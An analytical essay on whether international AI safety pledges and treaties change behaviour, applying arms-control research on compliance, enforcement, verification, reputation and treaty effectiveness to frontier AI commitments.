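# Do international AI safety norms work? Compliance, enforcement and the arms-control record

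## What counts as an AI safety norm, and what it means for one to work

An international AI safety norm is an expectation, shared by actors in several countries, about how governments and companies should develop and release AI systems that could do serious harm. Most such norms concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2023, governments and developers have written many of them down in summit declarations, company pledges and a treaty. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, December 2026) reported ten more principles, signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, among others. Most of these promises carry no inspection or penalty, and whether they change what anyone does is an open question. Arms control offers the longest record for comparison, because states have made and broken promises about dangerous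 technology for decades.

Suppose a company promises to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user to build a biological weapon, and then releases one untested. Would anyone find out, and would the company face any consequences? On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate", and the governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. An employee might therefore report the missing test, or an outside evaluator might notice that the company had not asked for an evaluation. But the declaration contains no penalty, and the company could cite the words "as appropriate" to argue that it had kept its commitments.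 The declaration also names no international body to check whether governments keep theirs. The Canadian technology site BetaKit, in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

### Norms, soft law and treaties

A norm can be unwritten. For example, the expectation that developers test frontier models before release is a norm wherever developers, governments and customers share it. Soft law is a written commitment that is not legally binding. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed in the policy database AGORA, sixteen companies voluntarily pledged in May 2024 to assess risks before deployment and to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework contains a company's rules on which dangerous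 capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A treaty binds states under international law once they have ratified it and it has entered into force.

The AI example of a treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May 2026. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio.hu summarised in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), calls this "expressive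 hard law" because it has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, and governments gain the reputational benefit of signing before they take on much of the burden. Signing still has some legal effect, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

A norm's legal form is thus a poor guide to its strength. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect, although the EU has declared that it will apply the principles to private actors through its AI Act. Soft law is usually less precise and harder to enforce than binding rules, but it can still carry force and be adopted, according to LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for global AI bodies.

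Some AI safety norms are also overlapping commitments, meaning that several instruments cover the same conduct for some of the same actors. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, signed the Seoul pledge, the Paris text and the December principles. It is not obvious whether the newest instrument makes the older ones more or less believable.

### Compliance, effectiveness and deterrence

Saying that a norm works can mean at least three things. Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is how much the rule changes behaviour compared with what would have happened without it. Deterrence is narrower than effectiveness. It occurs when an actor refrains from a breach because it expects to lose more than it would gain.

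Compliance compares what an actor did with the limit it accepted, while effectiveness compares the same conduct with what the actor would otherwise have done, which nobody observes. A state that has never wanted a certain missile and has no plans to build any could sign a ban and comply perfectly without the ban changing anything. Another state that would have built 500 missiles could accept a limit of 100 and build 200, which is a serious breach but still leaves 300 fewer missiles than there would have been.

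Both patterns have occurred in practice. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, points out that for most of their history the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance looked nearly perfect, although the Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures, and the quotas saved hardly any whales. He says the same of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for the many states that had no weapons programme to give up, though this too is a judgement about what those states would have done without it. In the former Soviet states, economic collapse cut pollution so much that they met environmental treaties without trying. Los Angeles is an example of the opposite pattern. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days in a year, while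 the estimate for 1999 was under sixty. It was still in breach, but the air was much better, and the Clean Air Act was probably responsible for some of the improvement.

Raustiala adds a reason to distrust high compliance rates in international affairs in particular. States write their own treaties and must consent to them, so they can set the standard at a level they already meet, whereas a national legislature can impose a rule on people who dislike it. A company that drafts its own safety framework can also set standards it already meets.

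A rule can also be effective without deterring anyone. It can work by persuasion, by replacing several standards with one, or by bringing help to those who lack the means to comply. EUNPDC, a European network of think tanks on non-proliferation, lists deliberate cheating, domestic politics, lack of national capacity and honest disagreement over a treaty's meaning among the reasons states fall short. Threats are of little use against most of these, just as a fine would not help a company that could not hire the evaluators it needed.

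Against a deliberate cheat, the classic statement is by Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written at the RAND Corporation: the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. One can put this as a simple inequality. If G is the gain from a breach, C the cost of the penalty, and P the chance that the penalty actually arrives, a calculating actor holds back only when

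P × C > G.

The values of P and C that matter here are the ones the potential violator perceives. Credibility, the degree to which others believe that a promise will be kept or a penalty imposed, is therefore separate from the penalty written in a text.

### From breach to penalty

Enforcement runs through four steps. Somebody must detect the breach. Somebody must attribute it, which means establishing who was responsible and that the act really broke the rule. Those with the power to respond must decide to do so. Then they must impose a cost that hurts. The steps form a chain, so P is the product of the chances that each succeeds once the previous ones have. If every step works four times in five, the penalty arrives only 41% of the time, and it must be about two and a half times the gain to deter. If governments decide to act just one time in ten while the other steps stay at four in five,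 the penalty must be nearly twenty times the gain, and perfect detection would bring that down only to about sixteen. If any step fails outright, P is zero and the size of the penalty is irrelevant. (The arithmetic covers formal penalties. Mere suspicion can already cost a company customers or staff.)

Detection depends on verification, the means by which parties check whether others comply. The arms-control analyst Brad Roberts observed in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001) that verification had become much harder in the forty years since Iklé's work. Watching for secret nuclear tests had meant pointing a few advanced technologies at Soviet test sites. In biology, defensive work is legal and offensive work is not, but the two look alike, and some of the work may happen in private facilities. AI testing is closer to the biological case, since it happens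 on a company's own computers and a skipped test leaves no physical evidence.

Attribution can fail even when the accuser is sure. Roberts recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration could not convince its allies, many of whom came to doubt American evidence in general. Roberts suspects that the allies also found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to commit to punishment.

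That reluctance also affects the decision itself. Roberts writes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's, because cheating far away did not threaten them. It might be similarly hard to find anyone willing to enforce an AI testing pledge if the harm from a breach seemed remote or fell on somebody else.

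Iklé distinguished responses to a violation that only restore the military balance from those that also punish the violator. Restoration is a weak deterrent, because a violator who is caught ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement, and one who is not caught gains an advantage. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punishment deters better, but the punisher has to spend money on defence and risk a sharper arms race, so a violator may bet that the others will not do it. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, a United Nations study of weapons treaties, likewise treat establishing a breach, agreeing on a procedure and finding the tools to respond as separate problems.

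All four steps can fail if they take too long. The response window is the time a party has to act on a breach before it gives the violator a decisive advantage. A penalty imposed after that window may still punish the violator, but it comes too late to protect anyone.

Five arms-control treaties recur in this debate, and they equip the steps very differently.

- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all members except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons, and relies on IAEA safeguards: inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency to detect diversion of nuclear material.
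- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has a standing organisation that inspects sites and investigates allegations.
- The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, and lapsed in 2019 after the United States withdrew.
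- New START, whose term ran from 2011 to February 2026, capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy and gave each side inspection rights.

### The missing counterfactual

In *Guest Post by Yon Lupu*, the political scientist starts from the lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their international obligations almost all of the time, and asks whether they would have done so anyway. Those who accept a rule often already meant to follow it, and this selection effect distorts compliance as a measure of whether the rule works.

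Suppose 60 out of 100 states sign a ban on a weapon. Ten years later, 57 of the signatories (95%) don't have the weapon, compared with 10 of the 40 states that didn't sign (25%). If 55 of the signatories would have gone without the weapon anyway, the ban changed the conduct of only two states, despite the large difference between the two groups.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein revisited earlier research on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty and asked whether states complied because of the commitment or because of the conditions that had led them to accept it. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen out the unwilling and constrain those who join, and they also disputed her statistical method. They are right that evidence of screening does not disprove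 constraint, but we cannot tell from a compliance rate alone how much of each there was.

Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. Roberts notes that some states have signed arms-control agreements intending to cheat, and rivals tend to negotiate limits on the weapons they are most tempted to build. A treaty with such members may have a dismal compliance record and still have restrained them.

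The cleanest remedy is a natural experiment, in which a rule changes in one place while most other things stay the same. These are rare and seldom perfect. Raustiala reports that the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months after Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably. However, most of the fast drivers came from other states, and the lack of a limit may have drawn them there. When no such experiment exists, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the rule and defend that reconstruction.

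The comparison is especially hard to make for AI. There are few frontier developers, and a company that was already testing its models did not have to change anything when it promised to test them. Companies outside a pledge are not a clean control group either. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris text, but both had signed at Seoul, and a company that has signed nothing may test because its customers expect it to.

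Researchers have studied the problem in several ways. Theorists work out under what conditions an actor would keep a promise that nobody can enforce, but only observation can show how often those conditions hold. Statistical studies compare many states under many treaties and can estimate an average effect, to the extent that they correct for selection. Experiments avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning who hears of a broken promise, but a respondent's disapproval does not show that a government would impose sanctions. Case histories of nuclear, chemical, biological, missile and cyber agreements can trace a single breach from detection to penalty and show where the process failed, though what would have happened otherwise remains open to argument. The conduct of AI companies and governments since 2023 is the most direct evidence, but there is the least of it. It is also better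 for judging compliance than effect. Comparing successive pledges by the same actors can reveal whether new promises reinforce old ones or quietly replace them. Technical work on verification can estimate whether inspectors would catch a violation in time to respond, but not whether anyone would be willing to act.

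## Theories of why states and companies keep promises that nobody can enforce

Theories of compliance start from different assumptions about whether states normally keep their promises. Louis Henkin assumed that they mostly do, while realists since Machiavelli have assumed that states break their word whenever it suits them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that neither claim can be tested statistically. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to say how to score that record. The assumption still matters because it affects whether a government should help AI companies keep their promises or threaten to punish them if they don't.

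### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes think it more useful to assume that states generally intend to comply with treaties. Recalculating the costs and benefits of every obligation takes officials' time, so ministries tend to follow the existing rule. States can also refuse to sign treaties that go against their interests, and years of negotiation shape both the text and each government's idea of what it wants. Officials feel bound by law too, much as other people do.

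When a state falls short, they look first for causes other than cheating. The rule may be vague. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars "along the periphery" of their territory. The Soviet Union could argue that its radars about 400 kilometres from the border met this rule, but not the one it later built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the border. A state may also lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help with reporting. Some changes also take years, so measuring compliance at a single point can make a treaty look worse than it is.

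More precise drafting helps only partly, because detail creates loopholes. Chayes and Chayes prefer better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, more openness, and what they call jawboning, which means making a government justify its conduct until it must either conform or openly defy the rule. They would keep sanctions for egregious cases, because sanctions are costly and hard to organise. They also do not expect perfect compliance. American police tolerate driving about ten miles an hour over the limit, and a treaty can likewise survive many breaches that do not threaten its central bargain.

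In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) dispute the view, which they call the managerial school, that enforcement matters little because states mostly comply with treaties without it. They accept that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but this may be because states prefer treaties that need little enforcement. Similarly, if a school district cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75% and they still played few wrong notes at concerts, this wouldn't show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

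Downs and colleagues define depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some famous agreements were shallow. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972, part of SALT I, froze land-based missile launchers at a level that let the Soviet Union finish those it was building, while the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Even the Montreal Protocol, a favourite example of the managerial school, mostly required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, according to research that Downs and colleagues cite.

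The INF Treaty and the 1991 START agreement on long-range nuclear weapons fit their argument badly, because both required deep cuts without provisions for punishing a breach. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was vanishing, so its earlier conduct is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That answer is more convincing for START than for the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

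Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but they had little success because hardly anyone could check what captains did there. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes stress that the new rule was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Since both factors were present, we cannot tell from this case whether easy monitoring or the threat of detention would have been enough alone.

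The Krasnoyarsk radar, which Chayes and Chayes offer as an example of successful persuasion, is a similarly ambiguous case. After years of argument, the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar, but the United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the issue. Chayes and Chayes also report that Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling only when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Persuasion seems to have worked best when the persuader could also withhold something the other state wanted.

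The two schools may therefore be right about different promises. Help and clearer wording can fix unintentional breaches, but they give an actor no reason to keep a promise when breaking it would bring a large gain. Downs and colleagues add that rule-makers may want some room to break their own rules. They argue that leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still protect an industry when it offers enough political support. AI companies that draft their own pledges have a similar reason to keep penalties low.

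### When a penalty deters

The deterrence condition, P × C > G, becomes more informative when we split P, the chance that a penalty arrives, into two parts. Let d be the chance that others detect a breach, and s the chance that they impose a penalty once they have detected it. The condition is then

d × s × C > G.

Suppose the gain G is 10 and the penalty C is 40. If punishment always follows detection, the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter a violation. If punishment follows only half the time, the chance of detection must exceed 50%. If punishment follows one time in five, even perfect detection is not enough, because the expected penalty is only 8.

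Economists have studied ordinary crime in this way since Gary Becker's work in 1968. Chayes and Chayes object that nobody can put numbers on the inequality's terms in international affairs. They are right, but the inequality can still show when adding inspectors would be wasted effort.

Iklé examined this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". As Roberts recounts, he wanted governments to study how a violator might escape punishment as well as detection. He expected little from world opinion, and wrote that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The injured state might drop the matter to protect a policy it cared about more. An international organisation could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could exploit the organisation's weaknesses. The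 value of s might therefore be low even when everyone agreed about the facts.

In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, the Chayeses, who belong to the managerial school, argue that a high chance of discovery deters violations even without sanctions, because discovery reduces what the violator gains. That makes sense for a secret weapon whose value lies in surprise, but it is less convincing for an AI model released without the promised tests, since the company could keep selling it after the news came out.

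### When the future is enough

An actor that breaks a promise can lose the future cooperation of others, even without a formal penalty. Scholars usually analyse this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which, according to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, has largely shaped work on international institutions since the mid-1980s.

Imagine two AI companies that have promised each other to test every model fully before release. In each round a company either tests or skips the tests to get to market sooner. The payoffs are:

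- T, the temptation: what a company gets if it skips the tests while its rival does them.
- R, the reward: what each gets if both test.
- P, the punishment: what each gets if both skip. (P is a payoff here, not a probability.)

A company does best if it skips testing while its rival tests (T), second best if both test (R), third best if both skip (P), and worst if it tests while its rival skips. In a single round, each company does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and get P, although both would have preferred R.

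Repetition can change this. Suppose each company tests until the other skips, and never tests again after that, which theorists call the grim strategy. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a company puts on the next round compared with the present one. Testing forever is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Skipping now brings T once and P in every later round, or T + wP/(1 − w). Testing is at least as good when

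w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the weight must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, for a party to keep its promise. At a weight of 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 9. At 0.3, keeping it is worth about 4.3 and breaking it about 5.4. The weight reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A company that values next year's profit at 80% of this year's, but sees only a 60% chance that it will still be competing, has a weight of 0.48, which is below 0.5, so it breaks its promise.

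The bargain fails when there are too few rounds. If both companies know that the tenth round is the last, neither has a reason to test in it. Testing in the ninth round then can't encourage the other company to test in the tenth, so neither has a reason to test in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A large enough prize for cheating also breaks cooperation. If T, the payoff from cheating, rises from 5 to 21, the weight each side must place on future payoffs rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the prize is so decisive that the winner no longer needs its rival's cooperation, the threat of future punishment disappears and no amount of patience can sustain cooperation.

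Promises are also harder to sustain when violations can be hidden. Suppose a company detects its rival's skipped test only some of the time. With the original payoffs and a weight of 0.8, the chance of detection must be at least 25% in each round for the promise to hold, and with a weight of 0.5 it must be 100%.

Downs and colleagues use the same logic to show why deeper promises need more enforcement. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each values a payoff next period at 95% of the same payoff now. A pact to cut tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats would face two periods of retaliation, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but as cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the pact.

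### Why states refuse inspection

A state that is keeping its word could let its rivals inspect for hidden violations, and both sides could then save the cost of an arms race. This seldom happens, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An inspection has to reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack.

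The model has one state that may arm in secret and another that may monitor it. In each period the secret effort succeeds with some probability, and success is visible. If the effort fails, the other side may still detect the attempt. With a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of detecting a failed attempt, the other side learns of the cheating in 28% of periods. The cheating state then loses whatever the deal was giving it. A deal is possible if that expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain from arming, net of its cost.

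Giving inspectors more access makes them more likely to detect cheating, but what they learn may also help the monitoring state in a war. Suppose a government will cheat unless inspectors would catch it at least half the time, but any inspection able to catch more than 30% of cheating would also reveal enough military secrets to make attacking that government worthwhile. Then no level of inspection is both safe and enough to deter cheating, even if both governments would prefer a deal to an arms race.

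Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though it had no weapons programme left to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

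They also argue that limits on large warships succeeded between the wars because spies could verify them reliably. Verification may have been less reliable for naval limits in general. Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty, and report that the cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced.

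New technology does not necessarily ease the trade-off. Small satellites and AI can help monitor an agreement, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools which also improve espionage make openness more dangerous. AI is also difficult to limit because the same technology often has civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes how states may want to limit a costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. For companies, inspection carries a commercial risk, because an evaluator with enough access to confirm that a company has done its safety tests might also learn how it trains its models.

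### Reputation, and actors who have already lost it

Concern for reputation can also lead states and companies to keep their promises. In *Reputation and International Law* (2008), Andrew Guzman treats a reputation for compliance as an asset because it lets a state make credible commitments later. In his wider theory, even selfish states often comply because they fear that others will stop cooperating, punish them or trust them less. The injured party can respond directly to a breach, but the breach can also hurt the violator's reputation with anyone who might deal with it in future.

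Reputation does least to deter the actors who cause the most concern. Suppose future agreements are worth 100 to an actor everyone trusts, and proportionately less to one others trust less. If a breach lowers trust in an actor from 90% to 50%, that actor loses 40. If it lowers trust in a known cheat from 10% to 5%, the cheat loses only 5. A breach that gains either of them 10 would therefore leave the trusted actor worse off and the cheat better off.

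A bad record does not necessarily keep an actor out of new agreements, however. American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations, yet the two countries signed the INF Treaty in 1987 with the Krasnoyarsk dispute still unresolved. Roberts counts more than 30 arms-control measures that the United States joined in the four decades after Iklé wrote, and infers that American leaders did not consider cheating serious enough to give up on such measures. In 1987 the Soviet Union also accepted extensive inspection on its own territory. A state with a poor reputation may therefore have to accept inspection when a trusted partner would only have to give its word. In the same way, an AI company that has broken a pledge might have to admit outside evaluators before others will believe a new one.

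Scholars usually measure the harm a bad reputation does to a state by the treaties it is shut out of. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* points out that, on that view, international law may be powerless in matters of security, where the stakes are much higher. The article proposes that breaking the law can also mark a state as a security threat. Iklé similarly argued that a violation should remove doubts about the violator's intentions and lead others to rearm. Unlike exclusion from treaties, that response can hurt even a state that nobody trusted, if the new breach is worse than others expected.

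Whether a reputation carries from one field to another depends on what observers think caused the breach. A government that missed a reporting deadline because it lacked trained staff may miss other deadlines, but this is little evidence of whether it would build a banned weapon. If it lied because it stood to gain, others have reason to doubt its word wherever the temptation is similar. Likewise, when a company breaks a promise about users' privacy, customers may still trust its safety tests if they blame a careless engineer, but probably should not if they blame its management. A single score for trustworthiness can therefore mislead. Iraq's neighbours, for example, could not have inferred its conduct on one border from its conduct on another.

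Reputation may not restrain a minister or chief executive who expects to leave soon, because they can gain from a breach and leave a successor to deal with the damage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case in which the United States alone acquires AI powerful enough to give it a decisive and lasting advantage. It could promise publicly not to use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. For reputation to hold it to that promise, the damage from a breach would have to outweigh a far larger gain than most breaches offer, and the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or lose office. States also usually hold one another to account in later dealings, which they can do only if they still have some leverage.

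Patell and Guest think such a promise could still help. Rivals would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, or whether the United States would want to exploit it, so some added reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. But this argument depends on their uncertainty, and the promise would become harder to believe as the advantage became more certain.

### How a norm becomes a habit

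The theories so far assume that actors weigh gains against losses. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how people come to stop doing this, through a norm's three-stage life cycle. A norm emerges when committed advocates, or "norm entrepreneurs", persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough governments adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades, as others join for legitimacy and standing. Finally, officials and professionals internalise the norm and follow it without much debate.

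Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of states, but which states adopt the norm also matters, because some are essential to achieving its purpose. A ban on landmines, for instance, depends heavily on the countries that make and use the mines. Many norms never reach the tipping point.

Motives can differ from stage to stage. A government that joins during the cascade may care only about its image, but its officials may later treat the rule as part of their job, much like the bureaucratic routine that Chayes and Chayes describe. Simmons observes that scholars who explain compliance by shared norms do not rule out coercion as a way of spreading them.

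The life cycle is easier to recognise afterwards than to predict, because the theory gives no precise way to tell whether a norm with a handful of supporters is about to spread or fail. It also fits frontier AI imperfectly. There are so few leading developers that a third of them could mean two or three companies, and one holdout might undo the arrangement. Habits take time to form, and a safety team's tests may become obsolete with the next model. But a company can build a test into its release procedure quite quickly, and an engineer who wants to skip it must then persuade colleagues to make an exception.

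### What the theories predict for AI pledges

Most of these theories were first developed for states, and companies differ from states. National courts and regulators can punish a company, and its employees or customers can leave. But a company can also go bankrupt, which shortens its planning horizon and weakens the threat of future punishment. Allowing for this, the theories lead to different expectations about AI pledges.

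| Theory | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial school | Most breaches come from vague wording, missing expertise or lack of time, and decline with help and clearer rules | Well-resourced companies deliberately break clear promises |
| Enforcement school | Actors keep cheap promises, but break or weaken those that delay a valuable release unless a penalty is likely | Actors keep costly promises for years with no penalty in prospect |
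| Reputation | Actors keep promises better when outsiders can observe them and when they need trust for later deals | Public exposure of a breach costs the violator nothing, or secrecy makes no difference to conduct |
| Norm life cycle | Testing spreads from a few leaders to most developers, and then survives new management and tougher competition | Developers abandon established practices as soon as a rival does |
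| Inspection trade-off | Actors accept checks that reveal little else, and refuse those that expose commercial or military secrets | Rivals readily grant deep access without protection for their secrets |

A high compliance rate on undemanding pledges would do little to decide between the managerial and enforcement schools, because both expect it. The most informative case is a clear promise, such as one to finish testing before release, made by a company that has the staff and money to keep it but would lose ground to a competitor by doing so. If such companies usually finish their tests with no penalty in sight, that would be hard for the enforcement school to explain. If they release early, reputation theory predicts that they will hide the breach or explain it away. A company that openly drops the promise and loses no customers, staff or partners would be evidence against both reputation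 theory and the idea that testing had become a habit.

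## Statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour

Statistical studies compare many states, or the same states over many years, to estimate what they would have done without a treaty. The results are good for trade and finance agreements, encouraging but disputed for the NPT, and discouraging for most other treaties.

### The average effect of a treaty

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt so far to measure whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman, who led the work over ten years, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team pooled the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis, which averages many estimates and gives more weight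 to the precise ones. Of the six fields compared, only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

The team also tested whether complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement made a difference in treaties outside trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement meant provisions for punishing members, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies. Only enforcement was associated with better results.

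This fits the deterrence condition, in which better detection achieves little if no penalty is likely to follow. But treaties with penalties usually also have a way to detect breaches, so the comparison cannot show how well penalties would work alone.

It also does not prove that adding penalties to a treaty would improve it. Governments decide which treaties get penalties, and their choices could bias the comparison. Enforcement would look more effective than it is if they accept penalties most readily where they already expect to comply, but they may instead insist on penalties where the temptation to cheat is greatest, which would have the opposite effect. The paper's significance statement lists treaties with enforcement mechanisms, alongside trade and finance treaties, as an exception to the general failure. Poirier and Hoffman more cautiously say that enforcement has the potential to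 improve other treaties, which is as much as the evidence supports.

Surprisingly, the effects were largest in studies that measured from signing, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the experience of negotiating and signing may matter more than the legal obligation. If so, non-binding AI pledges could have much of a treaty's influence. But a government that has just decided to change its policy may sign a treaty because it matches the new policy, in which case the treaty would appear to cause a change that was already planned.

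Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization also did better than those negotiated through UN agencies, and treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because negotiators weaken a text until every country can accept it. That is plausible, but economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so their better results may partly reflect the good results for trade and finance treaties.

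Some of the results are hard to accept as effects of a treaty. Of all the treaties in the analysis, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful apparent effects, including more child labour, while the main postwar trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human-rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and then face few consequences for ignoring them. This could explain why a convention has no effect, but it hardly explains an increase in child labour. Differences in economic growth could explain both results, and outsiders may also have looked harder for abuses once the convention existed.

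The average is hard to interpret, because a tariff agreement and a missile ban have little in common. In their plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) said they would be "liberal" about which results to pool and would then examine why those results varied. This is a reasonable way to look for patterns. But if one treaty halves pollution and another achieves nothing, their average describes neither and would be a poor forecast for a treaty on AI.

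To compare such different outcomes, the team converted them into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is usually an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose two studies both find that a treaty cut violations by 4 percentage points, but the standard error is 2 points in the first and 1 point in the second, which has more data. Their Z-statistics are 2 and 4, although the estimated effect is the same. A high Z-statistic can therefore reflect a large dataset as well as a large effect, unless analysts adjust for the amount of data in each study.

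The poor result for security treaties could reflect a lack of research rather than failure. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or lack rigorous studies that could show a benefit. Even if each of the 224 studies had examined a different treaty, they would have covered less than 0.1% of the more than 250,000 in existence. The review is therefore good evidence that we should not assume a treaty works, but much weaker evidence that arms-control treaties fail.

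### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

Much of the disagreement about treaty effects stems from how researchers deal with the selection effect, as in the dispute between von Stein and Simmons over the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had made this promise imposed fewer restrictions than those that had not.

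Von Stein objected that the two groups might differ in ways that no dataset records. For example, a finance minister who is privately determined to keep markets open is more likely both to accept Article VIII and to avoid restrictions. She therefore used a statistical model with two linked parts, one predicting which countries accept the obligation and the other which comply. If countries that are unexpectedly willing to join also comply unexpectedly well, the model treats this as the result of a hidden common cause and subtracts it from the treaty's apparent effect. After this correction, she concluded that Article VIII itself did little to constrain states and mostly screened out those unwilling to comply.

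Simmons and Hopkins objected that the correction relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed. They instead matched countries that had accepted Article VIII with similar countries that had not, and found a substantial effect, close to Simmons's original estimate.

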